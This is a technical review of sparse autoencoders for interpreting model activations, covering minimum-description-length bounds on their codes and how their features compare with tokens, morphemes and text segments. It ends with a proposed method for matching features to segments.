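D is the number of features, B is the number of bits per non-zero strength, and log₂ D is the number of bits needed to name one feature. Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this bound to Bloom's layer 8 dictionary for GPT-2 small, with an L0 of 65 and D rounded to 25,000. They set B to 7, since an 8-bit number that is never negative doesn't need its sign bit. Naming a feature takes 14.6 bits, so the total is 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the raw activation at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits.

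These figures exaggerate how well the SAE compresses, because its reconstruction captures only 93 per cent of the variance in the activations. A code for the raw numbers could also save bits by being equally inaccurate. According to rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy codes, an ideal code with an error of 7 per cent of the variance needs at most ½ log₂(1/0.07) ≈ 1.9 bits per number, or 1,473 bits for all 768. The SAE's 1,405 bits is only slightly lower.

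But 1,405 bits is also too high. The bound includes bits for the order in which the sender names the 65 features, which the receiver doesn't need. If all 25,000 features were active equally often, their entropies and the bits for the strengths would add up to about 1,107 bits. Real features have very unequal frequencies, which lowers the sum further. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) measured three SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and found that frequency roughly followed a power law with an exponent near −1, so the hundredth most common feature is about ten times as common as the thousandth. The rarest features were even rarer than the power law predicts.

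Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider an extremely sparse dictionary, with a separate feature for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Only one feature is active at a time, and identifying it takes 128 × log₂ 50,257 ≈ 1,999 bits. The paper reports a total of 13,993 bits, which is 1,999 multiplied by the 7 bits for the strength. Under the paper's own bound, the two should be added, for a total of about 2,006 bits. With this correction, the SAE still has the shortest code of the three, but the extremely sparse dictionary comes second, ahead of the raw activations.

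### Strokes, fragments and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues ran the full procedure on images instead of a language model. They trained SAEs on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, and compared the ones whose mean squared error was about 0.015. Rounding the strengths to roughly 5 bits changed the error by only about 0.0001.

Narrow dictionaries needed many active features per image, and most of the bits encoded how strongly each feature was active. Their features looked like small fragments that could belong to almost any digit. In very wide dictionaries, few features were active at once, but identifying each one took more bits, and the features looked like complete digits copied from the data. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest code, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

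This resembles the choice between letters, morphemes and whole words in a text lexicon. The shortest code had reusable parts, which is encouraging, but that judgement comes from looking at a sample of features, and digits are much simpler than language model activations.

### When a combined feature shortens the code

A larger dictionary often replaces one feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into separate features for its digits, its letters and encoded ASCII text. They also found dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. Some splits add a useful distinction, while others only take up dictionary entries.

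Ayonrinde and colleagues use a small model to work out when a split shortens the code. In the model, an activation can contain concept A, concept B, both or neither. One dictionary has a feature for A and a feature for B, and both are active when both concepts are present. The other has three features, "A only", "B only" and "A and B", and at most one is active at a time. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation equally well.

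If A and B each occur on a tenth of tokens, the first dictionary takes 2 × H(0.1) = 0.938 bits per token, however often they coincide. The second takes 2 × H(0.1 − q) + H(q), where q is the share of tokens with both:

| Share of tokens with both | Bits, two features | Bits, three features | L0, two features | L0, three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (chance) | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
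| 0.025 | 0.938 | 0.937 | 0.20 | 0.175 |
| 0.05 | 0.938 | 0.859 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The split always lowers L0, so training for sparsity alone favours it. But the split shortens the code only if A and B occur together at least about two and a half times as often as they would by chance.

An MDL text lexicon with a unigram code can store "walked" whole for a similar reason. The feature code has the same limitation as the unigram code because it encodes each feature's state separately. Encoding the states of A and B jointly would take 0.938 bits when they are independent and 0.848 bits when q is 0.05, whichever dictionary was used. So the preference for a combined feature comes partly from the code and partly from the activations.

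The two cases differ in how many bits it takes to store a new unit. An entry for "walked" takes a few dozen bits. A new feature for GPT-2 small needs a direction with 768 numbers, which takes 6,144 bits at 8 bits each. The "A and B" feature saves 0.079 bits per token, so it takes about 78,000 tokens to save as many bits as it uses.

The calculation also assumes that each concept is either present or absent, with no varying strength. If the strengths of A and B varied independently, a single "A and B" feature couldn't reproduce both, and the split would make the reconstruction worse.

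### Independent additivity and hierarchical codes

Sending the features separately uses more bits than necessary, but Ayonrinde and colleagues do it to preserve independent additivity, which lets a person understand each feature on its own. If e(z) is the explanation of a set of active features z₁, z₂ and so on, they require

e(z) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

For example, the explanations "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" combine into "the big blue bouncy ball". Under this requirement, the description length is also a sum, with one term for each feature. A decoder that combined features in more complicated ways might need fewer bits, but the effect of one feature could then depend on all the others. An MDL-SAE is therefore the shortest code only among readable ones.

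The requirement still allows some dependence between features. They can form trees, in which a child feature can be active only when its parent is. A person can read each tree separately, and the sender doesn't need to mention a child whose parent is inactive.

Suppose "animal" applies to 10 per cent of tokens and "bird" to 5 per cent. With overlapping features for "animal" and "bird", an ordinary code, which encodes each feature independently, needs H(0.1) + H(0.05) = 0.755 bits per token. If the dictionary instead has separate features for "bird" and "other animal", the same code needs 0.573 bits. A hierarchical code sends "animal" first and, only if it is active, whether the animal is a bird, which takes 0.469 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.569 bits. Keeping a general "animal" feature therefore lengthens the description under the ordinary code but not under the hierarchical one.

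Ayonrinde and colleagues show that when features are simply on or off, the hierarchical code is always shorter than the one with separate features. Here it saves only 0.004 bits, and its L0 is 0.15 instead of 0.10. If each active feature also needed a 7-bit strength, the higher L0 would add 0.35 bits. A hierarchical code with strengths is worthwhile only if the child's strength takes very few bits or improves the reconstruction.

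Some SAEs now have such a hierarchy built in. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each child feature to a parent, blocks the child whenever the parent is inactive, and periodically moves unused children to other parents. It avoided unwanted splitting as well as or better than existing methods, and found far more coherent parent-child pairs.

They also found that two features can be unrelated even if one is active only when the other is. One of their features was active mainly on time expressions such as "today" and "weekdays". Another, for "Republican" and "Democrat", was active only when the time feature was also weakly active. A hierarchical code could save bits by treating the political feature as a child of the time feature, although their meanings are unrelated. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the directions of both features to align with the child's concept.

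### The cost of storing the dictionary

The sum of entropies leaves out the dictionary itself. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that the sender transmits the dictionary only once, so with enough data its length hardly matters. They are right for an ordinary SAE. A dictionary with 25,000 × 768 numbers at 8 bits each takes 153.6 million bits. Over 300 million tokens, that is 0.51 bits per token, compared with 1,405 for the features. The SAEs in *Beyond Token Scale* are larger, with 65,536 features of 4,096 numbers, but their training text had a billion tokens, so the dictionary takes only about 2.1 bits per token, compared with a bound of 2,944 bits for the features when 128 are active at once.

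The dictionary makes up less than 0.1 per cent of the total description length, compared with 9.5 per cent for the lexicon and other overhead in de Marcken's text code, so storage adds almost no penalty for a wide dictionary. The penalty comes mainly from the bits needed to identify the active features. Doubling the GPT-2 dictionary to 50,000 features adds one bit for each active feature, but the code still becomes shorter if L0 falls from 65 to 62. Storing the extra features adds only half a bit per token.

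Storage matters for rare features. A feature that saves 10 bits each time it is active must be active about 615 times, or roughly once every 490,000 tokens, to offset the 6,144 bits needed to store it. If the calculation leaves storage out, any saving justifies a new feature.

In the extreme case, a dictionary has one feature for each of the 300 million activations in the data. Identifying a feature takes only 28 bits, so this dictionary looks about fifty times as compact as the real SAE, but storing it takes another 6,144 bits per token. On the training data, only this storage requirement rules it out. Testing the reconstructions on new text would also rule it out, since a memorised list is of little use for activations it doesn't contain.

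Older work on compressing images did include the dictionary's storage. *Sparse coding and dictionary learning based on the MDL principle* (Ramírez and Sapiro, 2010) adds up the bits for the reconstruction errors, the coefficients (its term for strengths) and the dictionary. For p features of m numbers each, learned from n samples, the dictionary takes m × p × log₂ n bits, or about 1.8 bits per token with the GPT-2 figures. Because the message includes the errors, it reproduces each image to its original precision, and nobody has to choose an error tolerance.

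Their program encodes each image patch by repeatedly activating the feature that shortens the message most, until no feature shortens it. It then deletes features that make the average message longer. On a set of photographs, it ended with 250 features and 4.08 bits per pixel, about half the 8 bits of an uncompressed pixel. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (Ramírez and Sapiro, 2011) extends the method so that the dictionary can grow as well as shrink. Researchers can thus use description length to choose the number of features as well as the sparsity.

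*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) builds a similar penalty into training. Its objective adds each feature's largest coefficient in the data to the usual error and sparsity terms. The extra term is zero only for a feature that is never used in the data, so it acts as a rough penalty for including a feature at all. It discourages keeping features that do little, though it doesn't measure description length in bits.

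### What ordinary training favours

Most SAE objectives have no such term. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, works out what the best possible dictionary looks like when training minimises only the squared error and the sum of the strengths.

An optimal dictionary can't have a feature that is active only when another is, unless both point in the same direction. For example, it can't have both "dog" and "labrador" if "dog" is active for every labrador, but it can have "labrador" and "other dogs", which are never active together. This splitting would happen even if the model represented dogs in general, so it is poor evidence that the model has no general concept.

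Dorrell tested this on Bloom's layer 8 dictionary for GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 sufficiently active features, no pair broke the rule on OpenWebText, the web pages the SAE was trained on. Some pairs did break it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a feature for French loan words is rarely active in English, but in French text it was active every time a grammatical feature for words meaning "as" or "like" was. Feature frequencies and overlaps change with the text, so the description length does too. An auditor should measure it on the kind of text the audit is about.

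Splitting also has no natural end. If an activation is the sum of two perpendicular features, each with strength 1, their strengths add up to 2. A single new feature pointing at that activation would need a strength of only √2 ≈ 1.41, so the penalty falls while the error stays the same. With enough features, the best dictionary has one for every direction in which the data lie, except for activations so close to the offset b that they need no feature. This dictionary is close to the memorised list of 300 million activations. Ordinary training has no storage term to rule it out, so researchers who stop at 25,000 features must have another reason for choosing that number.

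The number of features can also differ from the number of concepts because feature strengths can't be negative in a standard SAE. Dorrell proves that, in a one-dimensional case with a very small sparsity penalty, a quantity gets two features pointing in opposite directions if it is above its lowest value on more than half of the data, and one feature if this happens less often.

### When the best code mixes concepts

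With too few features to go round, the problem is the reverse. A feature may combine concepts that a person would want to see separately. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study when this happens. They define the rate as L0 and the distortion as the mean squared error. The third quantity, polysemanticity, measures how far the features mix concepts:

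P = average over features of (1 − c²)

Here c is the cosine similarity between a feature and the true concept closest to it. A feature that matches one concept exactly scores 0, and one that points halfway between two perpendicular concepts scores 0.5.

Their most general theorem is that a stricter limit on P can never improve the best achievable rate or distortion. This follows from the definitions, since a stricter limit only removes dictionaries from the choice. Sometimes it makes neither worse. To find out when it does make them worse, Mencattini and colleagues assume that concepts are perpendicular and either present or absent. For dictionaries that don't mix concepts, the distortion and the rate then add up to the average number of concepts present. If three are present on average and the rate (L0) is 2, the distortion is 1.

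A dictionary with room for only two features can't give each of three concepts, A, B and C, its own feature. It could represent B and C and leave out A, or it could mix concepts by using one feature for "A and B" together and the other for C. The mixed dictionary has the lower error if B occurs with A more often than without it. For example, if A and B each occur on 10 per cent of tokens and occur together on 6 per cent, leaving out A gives an error of 0.10. The mixed dictionary is wrong only when A or B occurs without the other, which gives an error of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

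Mencattini and colleagues count active features rather than bits, and they leave out the dictionary's storage. Counting bits leads to the same conclusion in this example, because the "A and B" feature takes H(0.06) = 0.327 bits per token and the B feature takes 0.469. The shorter code is also more accurate, but it has no separate feature for A or for B. A short description therefore doesn't guarantee readable features, even under a code that sends each feature separately.

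In experiments with 20 artificial concepts, stricter limits on mixing raised the L0 or the error. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that polysemanticity is largely a property of the data, and that better architectures alone won't remove it. They also tested nine measures that researchers use as stand-ins for interpretability. If one SAE has both a lower L0 and a lower error than another, they expect it to mix concepts more. Among TopK SAEs for Gemma, AutoInterp, in which a language model judges the explanations of features, gave the opposite order for 89 per cent of such pairs. Random scores would do so for 50 per cent. This is a reason to be cautious about AutoInterp, but it doesn't prove that the measure fails, because the theorem concerns the best possible SAE at each limit. A real SAE may have a lower L0, a lower error and less mixing than another simply because its training went better.

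### Blocks of directions

All these codes assume that a concept is a single direction. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses description length to test this assumption. Its dictionaries consist of blocks of several directions that become active together. A block can represent a concept that varies in more than one way, such as a curve with any orientation. Blocks fit independent additivity because each adds its own vector and can be studied separately.

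They divide the bits for each activation into four parts:

bits = log₂ C(G, k) + L(code) + L(residual) + L(dictionary) / N

The first part specifies which k of the G blocks are active, where C(G, k) is the number of possible choices. The second encodes the position within each active block. The third corrects the remaining error until it is within the tolerance, so that dictionaries of different accuracy can be compared. The last spreads the description length of the dictionary over N tokens, which are image patches in this case.

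For the second and third parts, a direction with variance σ² takes about ½ log₂(σ²/δ) bits when the allowed error is δ, so a direction whose variance is 16 times the allowed error takes 2 bits. A dictionary of G blocks, each with b directions in a d-dimensional space, takes ½ × G × b × (d − b) × log₂ N bits. With single directions (b = 1) and the GPT-2 figures, that would be about 0.9 bits per token.

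Blocks save bits mainly in specifying which features are active. Choosing 8 of 4,096 blocks takes 81 bits. If each block has three directions, an ordinary SAE would have to choose 24 of 12,288 features, which takes 247 bits. But a block needs a number for each of its directions, even those that barely matter for a particular activation. Larger blocks leave less error to correct but need more bits for these numbers.

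Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries of three types on activations from DINOv3, a vision model. They chose the tolerance by checking how rounding the activations affected the tasks that use them. Image classification and segmentation worked almost as well when only about 80 per cent of the variance remained, while depth estimation required about 90 per cent. A similar test on a language model, using its next-token loss, would make the first step of the MDL-SAE procedure less arbitrary.

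At the 80 per cent level, one type of block dictionary had a shorter code than the ordinary SAE at every width and sparsity tested. Its code was shortest with two to four directions per block, and another type's was shortest with one to three. Code length changes little around these block sizes, so Fel and colleagues trust the general advantage of blocks more than any particular size. When they allowed 16 directions per block, the blocks used only about three on average.

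In InceptionV1, an older vision model, individual neurons respond to curves within a narrow range of orientations, and so do the features of an ordinary SAE. A single block covered every orientation, so the SAE's format may have split one concept into many curve features. These results are all from vision models, and words may not vary as continuously as curves do. But if a language model has concepts of this kind, the shortest code for its activations would use blocks as units, and a text lexicon has no equivalent of a position within a block.

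### Why a short activation code need not contain text segments

The input to GPT-2's first layer shows how far the two description lengths can diverge. Apart from position, the activation there depends only on the token, so a dictionary with one feature for each of the 50,257 tokens reconstructs it exactly. Naming the token takes at most 15.6 bits, and storing the dictionary adds about one bit per token when spread over 300 million tokens. If only a small reconstruction error is allowed, it is hard to find a shorter code. The units of this code are the tokenizer's vocabulary, including "fulness", regardless of what an MDL lexicon of the same text contains. A dictionary could use "ful" and "ness" features instead only if training had happened to make the vector for "fulness" close to a sum of the vectors for "ful" and "ness".

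Activations in later layers contain information about more than the current token, but a feature dictionary still saves bits differently from a text lexicon. A lexicon can encode "united states" with one codeword. An ordinary SAE encodes every token's activation separately, so a feature for "united states" saves bits only if it replaces other features in the same activation. The "A and B" calculation also applies only to concepts that are active at the same position, but "walk" and "ed" are at successive positions. Their features can combine only if the model has carried information about "walk" forward to the position of "ed".

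Text lexicons and feature dictionaries also differ in how many bits it takes to store a new unit. At five bits a letter, "ness" takes 20 bits in a text lexicon and "the government of the united states" takes 175, counting spaces. As a feature, each would take 6,144 bits, regardless of the string's length. Adding a phrase to a text lexicon can therefore shorten the total description even if the phrase occurs only a few times. A feature must be used hundreds of times to do the same if the measure counts storage, but there is no minimum if it doesn't.

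The activation code has to reproduce whatever varies in the activations, whether or not it helps to compress the text. A feature that tracks position in the document may account for a lot of variance and take many bits, but no string corresponds to it. A distinction that matters for predicting the next word may account for so little variance that the shortest code within the error tolerance leaves it out. Setting the tolerance by the model's next-token loss reduces this second problem, because the dictionary must then preserve what the model uses for prediction. The features still need not correspond to strings, since a model can predict text well from features for topic, grammar or tone.

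## How to match learned features to text segments

To match features to text, researchers run text through the model and record where each feature is active. They have to check this by observation because the shortest code for activations may not use strings as its units, so a feature may not correspond to any particular string. Such studies have found features for tokens, words, grammatical categories and topics, sometimes in the same dictionary.

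### Features for common tokens and token pairs

The most detailed evidence about tokens comes from Bloom's dictionaries for GPT-2 small. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35 to 45 per cent of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70 per cent reconstruct common pairs of tokens. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so many features must belong to both groups.

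Dooms and Wilhelm ran the model on each token in its vocabulary, preceded only by the start-of-text marker. At layer 8, 76 per cent of the features were active on at least one of these tokens. They used these results to predict which tokens would activate each feature. For the 76 per cent, the prediction matched the feature's top token in 39 per cent of cases and at least one of its tokens in 66 per cent. The other features activated only with more context. The minority that respond to no common sequence of up to six tokens seemed, on inspection, to have richer meanings.

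The paper also labels the first 21 features at layer 8 by hand. Nine activate on one token or its close variants, including "told", "recipe" with "recipes", and the fragment "Ste". Others activate on groups of related words, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". One activates on the token after "sorry" or "apologize", and another on the "s" in expressions such as "20s". An MDL lexicon could match some of these features but not all, because it would use the same entry for every "s" and have no entry for the token after an apology.

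The size of an SAE's dictionary affects how closely its features follow tokens. A small dictionary has room for few features that respond to only one token or a handful. In a medium-sized dictionary, many features respond to several tokens each, and in a larger one, many respond to specific tokens. A researcher can therefore make the features look more like the tokenizer's vocabulary just by training a wider SAE on the same model.

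### Why frequent strings get their own features

Dooms and Wilhelm suspect that the SAE's training data is the cause. In OpenWebText, many short token sequences are more than a million times as common as an arbitrary sequence of the same length. SAE training minimises the total squared error, so it rewards reconstructing these common sequences very accurately. As expected, the error at layers 5, 8 and 11 was lower for more common tokens, and common sequences activated fewer features. The most common tokens tended to have their own feature, while rarer ones shared a feature with tokens of similar meaning.

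This explanation works only if the last few tokens largely determine an activation. To test this, the study compared activations for full prompts with those for only their last few tokens. The last three tokens were generally enough for a good approximation throughout GPT-2 small. Even in Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the activation at the end of a prompt was closest to the activation for its last token alone more than 20 per cent of the time, counting near-identical tokens such as capitalised forms.

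An MDL lexicon also favours frequent strings, so some overlap between features and segments is likely even if the model has learned nothing like a lexicon. The token pairs that Bloom's SAEs reconstruct especially well include "of the", "in the" and a comma followed by "but". An MDL segmenter that allows phrases might store the same strings, but only if each one saved more bits than it took to store.

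Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is a lookup table that stores one vector v(t) for each token t and adds it to the reconstruction:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + v(t)

At the start of training, v(t) is the activation for the token without any context. Training then adjusts the table along with the rest of the SAE. Since the table already represents the token itself, the features need to reconstruct only what the context adds.

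In GPT-2 small, SAEs with the table matched the accuracy of ordinary SAEs with about 25 per cent fewer active features, and they reached the ordinary SAEs' final scores 6 to 10 times as fast. Fewer than 5 per cent of their features were active on only one token. In Pythia-1.4B, substituting an ordinary SAE's reconstructions at layer 12 raised next-token loss by 7.6 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for an SAE with the table. At layer 20, the increases were 15.5 and 12.1 per cent.

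The token is evidently an efficient unit for encoding activations. Bloom's layer 8 dictionary uses 65 features per token at about 21.6 bits each, so using a quarter fewer features would save roughly 350 bits per token. Identifying the current token and storing the table would take about 17 of those bits. This result is about the description length of activations, so the same tokens can still be poor units for encoding text.

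Dooms and Wilhelm also scored 20 features from each of several SAEs without knowing which SAE they came from. On a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meanings), TopK SAEs averaged 1.7 without the table and 3.0 with it. They call these scores preliminary because the sample is small. Both models are small and old, and the Pythia SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens of text. A larger model may put more context into each activation, so the 35 to 45 per cent shouldn't be taken as an estimate for current models.

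### Does the model need its single-token features?

A feature that tracks a token might be a by-product of SAE training that the model never uses. Cho and colleagues tested this on features dominated by one vocabulary item and its variants. A feature qualified only if its strongest activation exceeded the next by a clear margin and at least 60 per cent of its twenty strongest activations were on the same string.

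In GPT-2 small, 4,227 features passed these two tests, but the dominant token began with a space for only 364 of them. GPT-2 marks the start of most words with a space, so most of the other features probably respond to word fragments, although some may respond to words that come after a quotation mark or line break. The study kept only the 364, and 91 per cent of those were at the input to the first layer. It reports a share of 1.48 per cent, which is the count for all twelve layers divided by the size of one layer's dictionary. As a share of all 294,912 features, the count is 0.12 per cent. Neither percentage is comparable with Dooms and Wilhelm's, which also includes features that several tokens share.

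For the causal test, the study removed a feature's contribution from the activation wherever the feature was active and measured the change in the target token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. In 178 of 208 layers, removing single-token features lowered the logit more than removing control features of similar strength, after correction for multiple tests. The layers came from seven combinations of model and SAE, including Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek models.

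The individual effects were often small. The logit changed by more than 0.1 (enough to alter a token's odds by about a tenth) for 58 per cent of features for numbers, 38 per cent of those for function words such as "the", and only 13 per cent of those for content nouns, which made up over half of the features. The selection method also favoured a positive result. For this test, Cho and colleagues chose features whose directions resembled the target token's own vector, so removing one would tend to lower that token's logit anyway. When they used controls that resembled the token's vector to a similar degree, the effect was still significant in eight of nine cases.

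This is reasonable evidence that models use some features for words that are also single tokens. It can't show whether the unit is the token or the word, because the study included only cases where the two coincide.

### Affixes and grammatical number

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) give evidence for morphemes. They searched Llama 3.2 1B for features specific to one of 15 languages and found 540 among about two million. A language model described what each feature responded to, and another model used the description to predict where the feature would be active in new text. These predictions had an average precision of 0.85 and an average recall of 0.64.

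The descriptions of Russian features in layers 4 and 6 mention morphemes, prefixes and connecting words. Those for layers 7 to 12 mention stems, suffixes, and markers of case, tense and aspect. Descriptions of German features in layers 2 and 5 mention stems and common endings, and a Korean feature around layer 9 concerns verb endings that mark tense or politeness.

These features are probably too broad to correspond to individual segments. The search kept only features active on more than 10 per cent of the tokens in a language, and few affixes are that common. A feature described as "suffixes" covers hundreds of possible entries in an MDL lexicon. One Turkish feature was also active on verb endings in Romance languages, so it may track a grammatical role rather than a particular ending. The study didn't check the features against a list of correctly segmented words. It gives some support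 to morphemes as a category, but little to the idea that each morpheme has its own feature.

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) tested one grammatical distinction much more closely. They used pairs of sentences such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park". In the plural sentence, they set a plural feature on the noun to its value in the singular sentence, then measured how far the model's preference shifted from plural to singular verbs. They averaged over hundreds of verbs so that the result wouldn't depend on "is" and "are" alone. In Gemma-2-2B, changing a single feature closed between 47 and 110 per cent of the gap in verb preference between the two sentences, depending on the sentence type. In Llama-3.1-8B, the leading feature closed between 33 and 88 per cent.

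These features came from the models' input vectors, before attention had combined any tokens. Words such as "teachers" are often single tokens, so the input has no boundary before the "s", yet an SAE can still separate plurality from the rest of the word. One plural feature in Pythia-70M is strongest on words for people and organisations, including "teachers", "women", "men" and "children". These words have no common plural ending, so the feature corresponds to a meaning rather than a string. That meaning isn't purely plurality, because the model has other plural features that favour physical objects or words about art and religion.

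Solinsky and Pakhomov also mention that Pythia-70M seems to use the same features to produce the last token of a singular verb whether the verb has one token or several. For example, its tokenizer keeps "uphold" whole but splits "upholds" into "up" and "holds". If this is right, the features for grammatical number don't depend on token boundaries, which suggests matching them to grammatical units rather than tokens. But they observed this incidentally in one small model and give no figures for it.

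A single token can activate several kinds of features. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) analyses the token "apples" at layer 8 of GPT-2 and finds separate features for plural nouns, countable nouns, fruits, and tokens ending in "s". Its labels are based on only the top five tokens for each feature, but if they are right, the MDL segment "s" would partly match both the plural-noun feature and the feature for tokens ending in "s".

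A category may also be spread across several features. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) accurately recovered a word's part of speech from SAE features, and memorising individual words didn't explain the result. The information came from compact groups of features, which didn't match parts of speech one to one. A test for only single matching features could therefore miss a unit that the dictionary represents with several features.

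### Word-like features in search models

Retrieval models turn documents and search queries into vectors so that a search engine can compare them. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 32,768 features on three of these models and treated each feature as a word in the document. They ranked documents with BM25, a standard formula that counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones.

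On a set of 15 search benchmarks, features from a model called Nomic scored 0.526 out of 1 when used as search terms, compared with 0.521 for the model's usual method and 0.419 for BM25 with ordinary words. Features from BERT, an older language model, scored only 0.245 without retrieval training, so how useful the features are as search terms depends heavily on what the model learned to do.

The features' frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies do. Under this law, the tenth most common item occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. This isn't strong evidence that the features are words, because the "words" produced by typing letters and spaces at random have a similar distribution. The pattern also isn't limited to retrieval models, since Peter and Søgaard report a power law for Gemma-2-2B.

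Clavié and colleagues had a language model sort the features into three types by content. About a third were lexical, such as one for the word "bridge" in any context. Another 10 per cent had a narrow meaning, such as one for both "buy" and "purchase". Most of the rest covered a broad topic such as archaeology or software development. The researchers reviewed 500 of the model's labels and agreed with all of them, though people may accept a label they are shown even if they would not have chosen it themselves. If the labels are right, words are an important unit in these dictionaries, but topics are more common.

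### What a direct test needs

No published study seems to have matched SAE features directly to the segments of an MDL lexicon. Ayonrinde and colleagues come closest in their use of MDL, but their method doesn't segment text. The studies above compare features with tokens, words or human categories, usually one at a time. A direct test would score MDL segments and all of these units on the same features and text.

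GPT-2 small is a practical place to start because Bloom's dictionaries and their training corpus, OpenWebText, are both public. The researcher computes an MDL lexicon from a sample of that corpus, repeating the search to find which segments are stable. Creutz and Lagus's program would be enough for stems and affixes, but a second lexicon that allows phrases is useful because many features respond to pairs of tokens.

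Next, the researcher aligns the segments with the tokens by marking the token that contains each segment's last character. For example, Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into n + ort + he + astern, so the segment "north" ends in the token "he" and "eastern" ends in "astern". An entry should count only where the segmentation uses it. If the segmenter leaves the name "Callan" whole, its first four letters aren't an occurrence of "call".

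Because of detokenization, a feature for "north" may become active only at the last token of the whole word. A second version of the score can therefore count activity at any token from the one where the segment ends to the last token of the word. This makes any unit easier to match, so the same rule must apply to tokens, morphemes and random strings.

### Scoring one feature against one segment

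Two numbers describe how well a feature and a segment match:

precision = tokens with both ÷ tokens where the feature is active

recall = tokens with both ÷ tokens where the segment ends

The F-score combines them:

F = 2 × tokens with both ÷ (tokens where the feature is active + tokens where the segment ends)

A feature counts as active only above a minimum strength. Dooms and Wilhelm recommend such a threshold because a weak activation often means that the feature hasn't detected anything.

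Precision has to be measured on ordinary running text. Suppose a segment ends at one token in 1,000, and a feature is active on 90 per cent of those tokens and 0.1 per cent of all others. Its precision in running text is only 0.47, because there are so many other tokens. In a test set where the segment ends at half the tokens, the same feature would have a precision of 0.999.

The following counts are invented. They show how one feature might score against the segment "ness" in a million tokens of text:

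| Kind of token | Tokens | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token "ness", where the segment "ness" ends | 560 | 550 | 10 |
| Longer token, where the segment "ness" ends | 440 | 170 | 270 |
| Token "ness", but not the segment | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| All other tokens | 998,960 | 140 | 998,820 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 900 | 999,100 |

Occurrences of the segment end at 1,000 token positions. The feature is active at 900 positions, including 720 of those 1,000. Its precision is 720/900 = 0.80, its recall is 720/1,000 = 0.72, and its F-score is 0.76. Taken alone, these scores suggest a good match.

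But the token "ness" matches slightly better. It occurs 600 times, and the feature is active on 590 of them, which gives a precision of 0.66, a recall of 0.98 and an F-score of 0.79. The second and third rows show why neither unit fits perfectly. The second row contains tokens such as "fulness", in which the segment is only part of a longer token. The feature is active on 39 per cent of these, but would be active on none if it responded only to the token "ness". The third row contains names that end in the token "ness" but that the segmenter left whole. The feature is active on all of them, which wouldn't happen if it responded only to the segment.

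With 30,000 segments and 24,576 features, a full comparison involves about 740 million such tables, and some pairs will match well by luck. Since 65 features are active at an average token, a segment that occurs only once will have about 65 features with perfect recall. The researcher should therefore ignore very rare segments, choose the best feature for each remaining segment on one half of the text, and report its score on the other half.

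### The rival units

The same procedure should score the tokenizer's tokens, morphemes from a hand-segmented word list, whole words and random substrings. Each random substring should match an MDL segment in length and approximate frequency. The random substrings should also end at token boundaries about as often as the MDL segments do, since most arbitrary substrings end in the middle of a token and would score badly for that reason alone.

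The lists of MDL segments, tokens and morphemes overlap, so average scores over all units would hide the most useful information. "Ness" is a token, a morpheme and probably an MDL segment, so a feature that matches it is evidence for all three. Tokens such as "fulness" and segments such as "north" in "northeastern" are better test cases because the segmentations differ there. If the features follow MDL segments, they should be active where a segment ends inside a longer token and inactive where the token is present but the segment is not.

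Scoring small groups of features is also worthwhile, given what Bondielli and colleagues found for parts of speech. For example, the researcher could count a segment as present when any of up to five chosen features is active. Larger groups fit almost anything, so every unit should have the same limit on group size.

### Layers, widths, seeds and an untrained model

A match at one layer of one dictionary is weak evidence. Tokens start with an advantage at the input to the first layer, while segments have a better chance of matching in later layers, once the model has combined the tokens of a word. If segments are the best match at only one dictionary width, the result may depend more on the number of features the researcher chose than on the model.

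The features an SAE learns also depend on the seed, the number that sets the random starting point of training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B and changed only the seed. Only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs were less consistent than those with a standard sparsity penalty. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers a way to measure this consistency in GPT-2 by training many SAEs and estimating the probability that a feature from one SAE reappears in another with nearly the same direction.

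For the direct test, the same segment should have a match in every trained SAE, and it matters less whether the matching feature is the same one. A researcher could train five SAEs and report how many segments have a good match in all five. If "ness" has a good match in all five but "north" has one in only a single SAE, the result for "north" shouldn't count for much.

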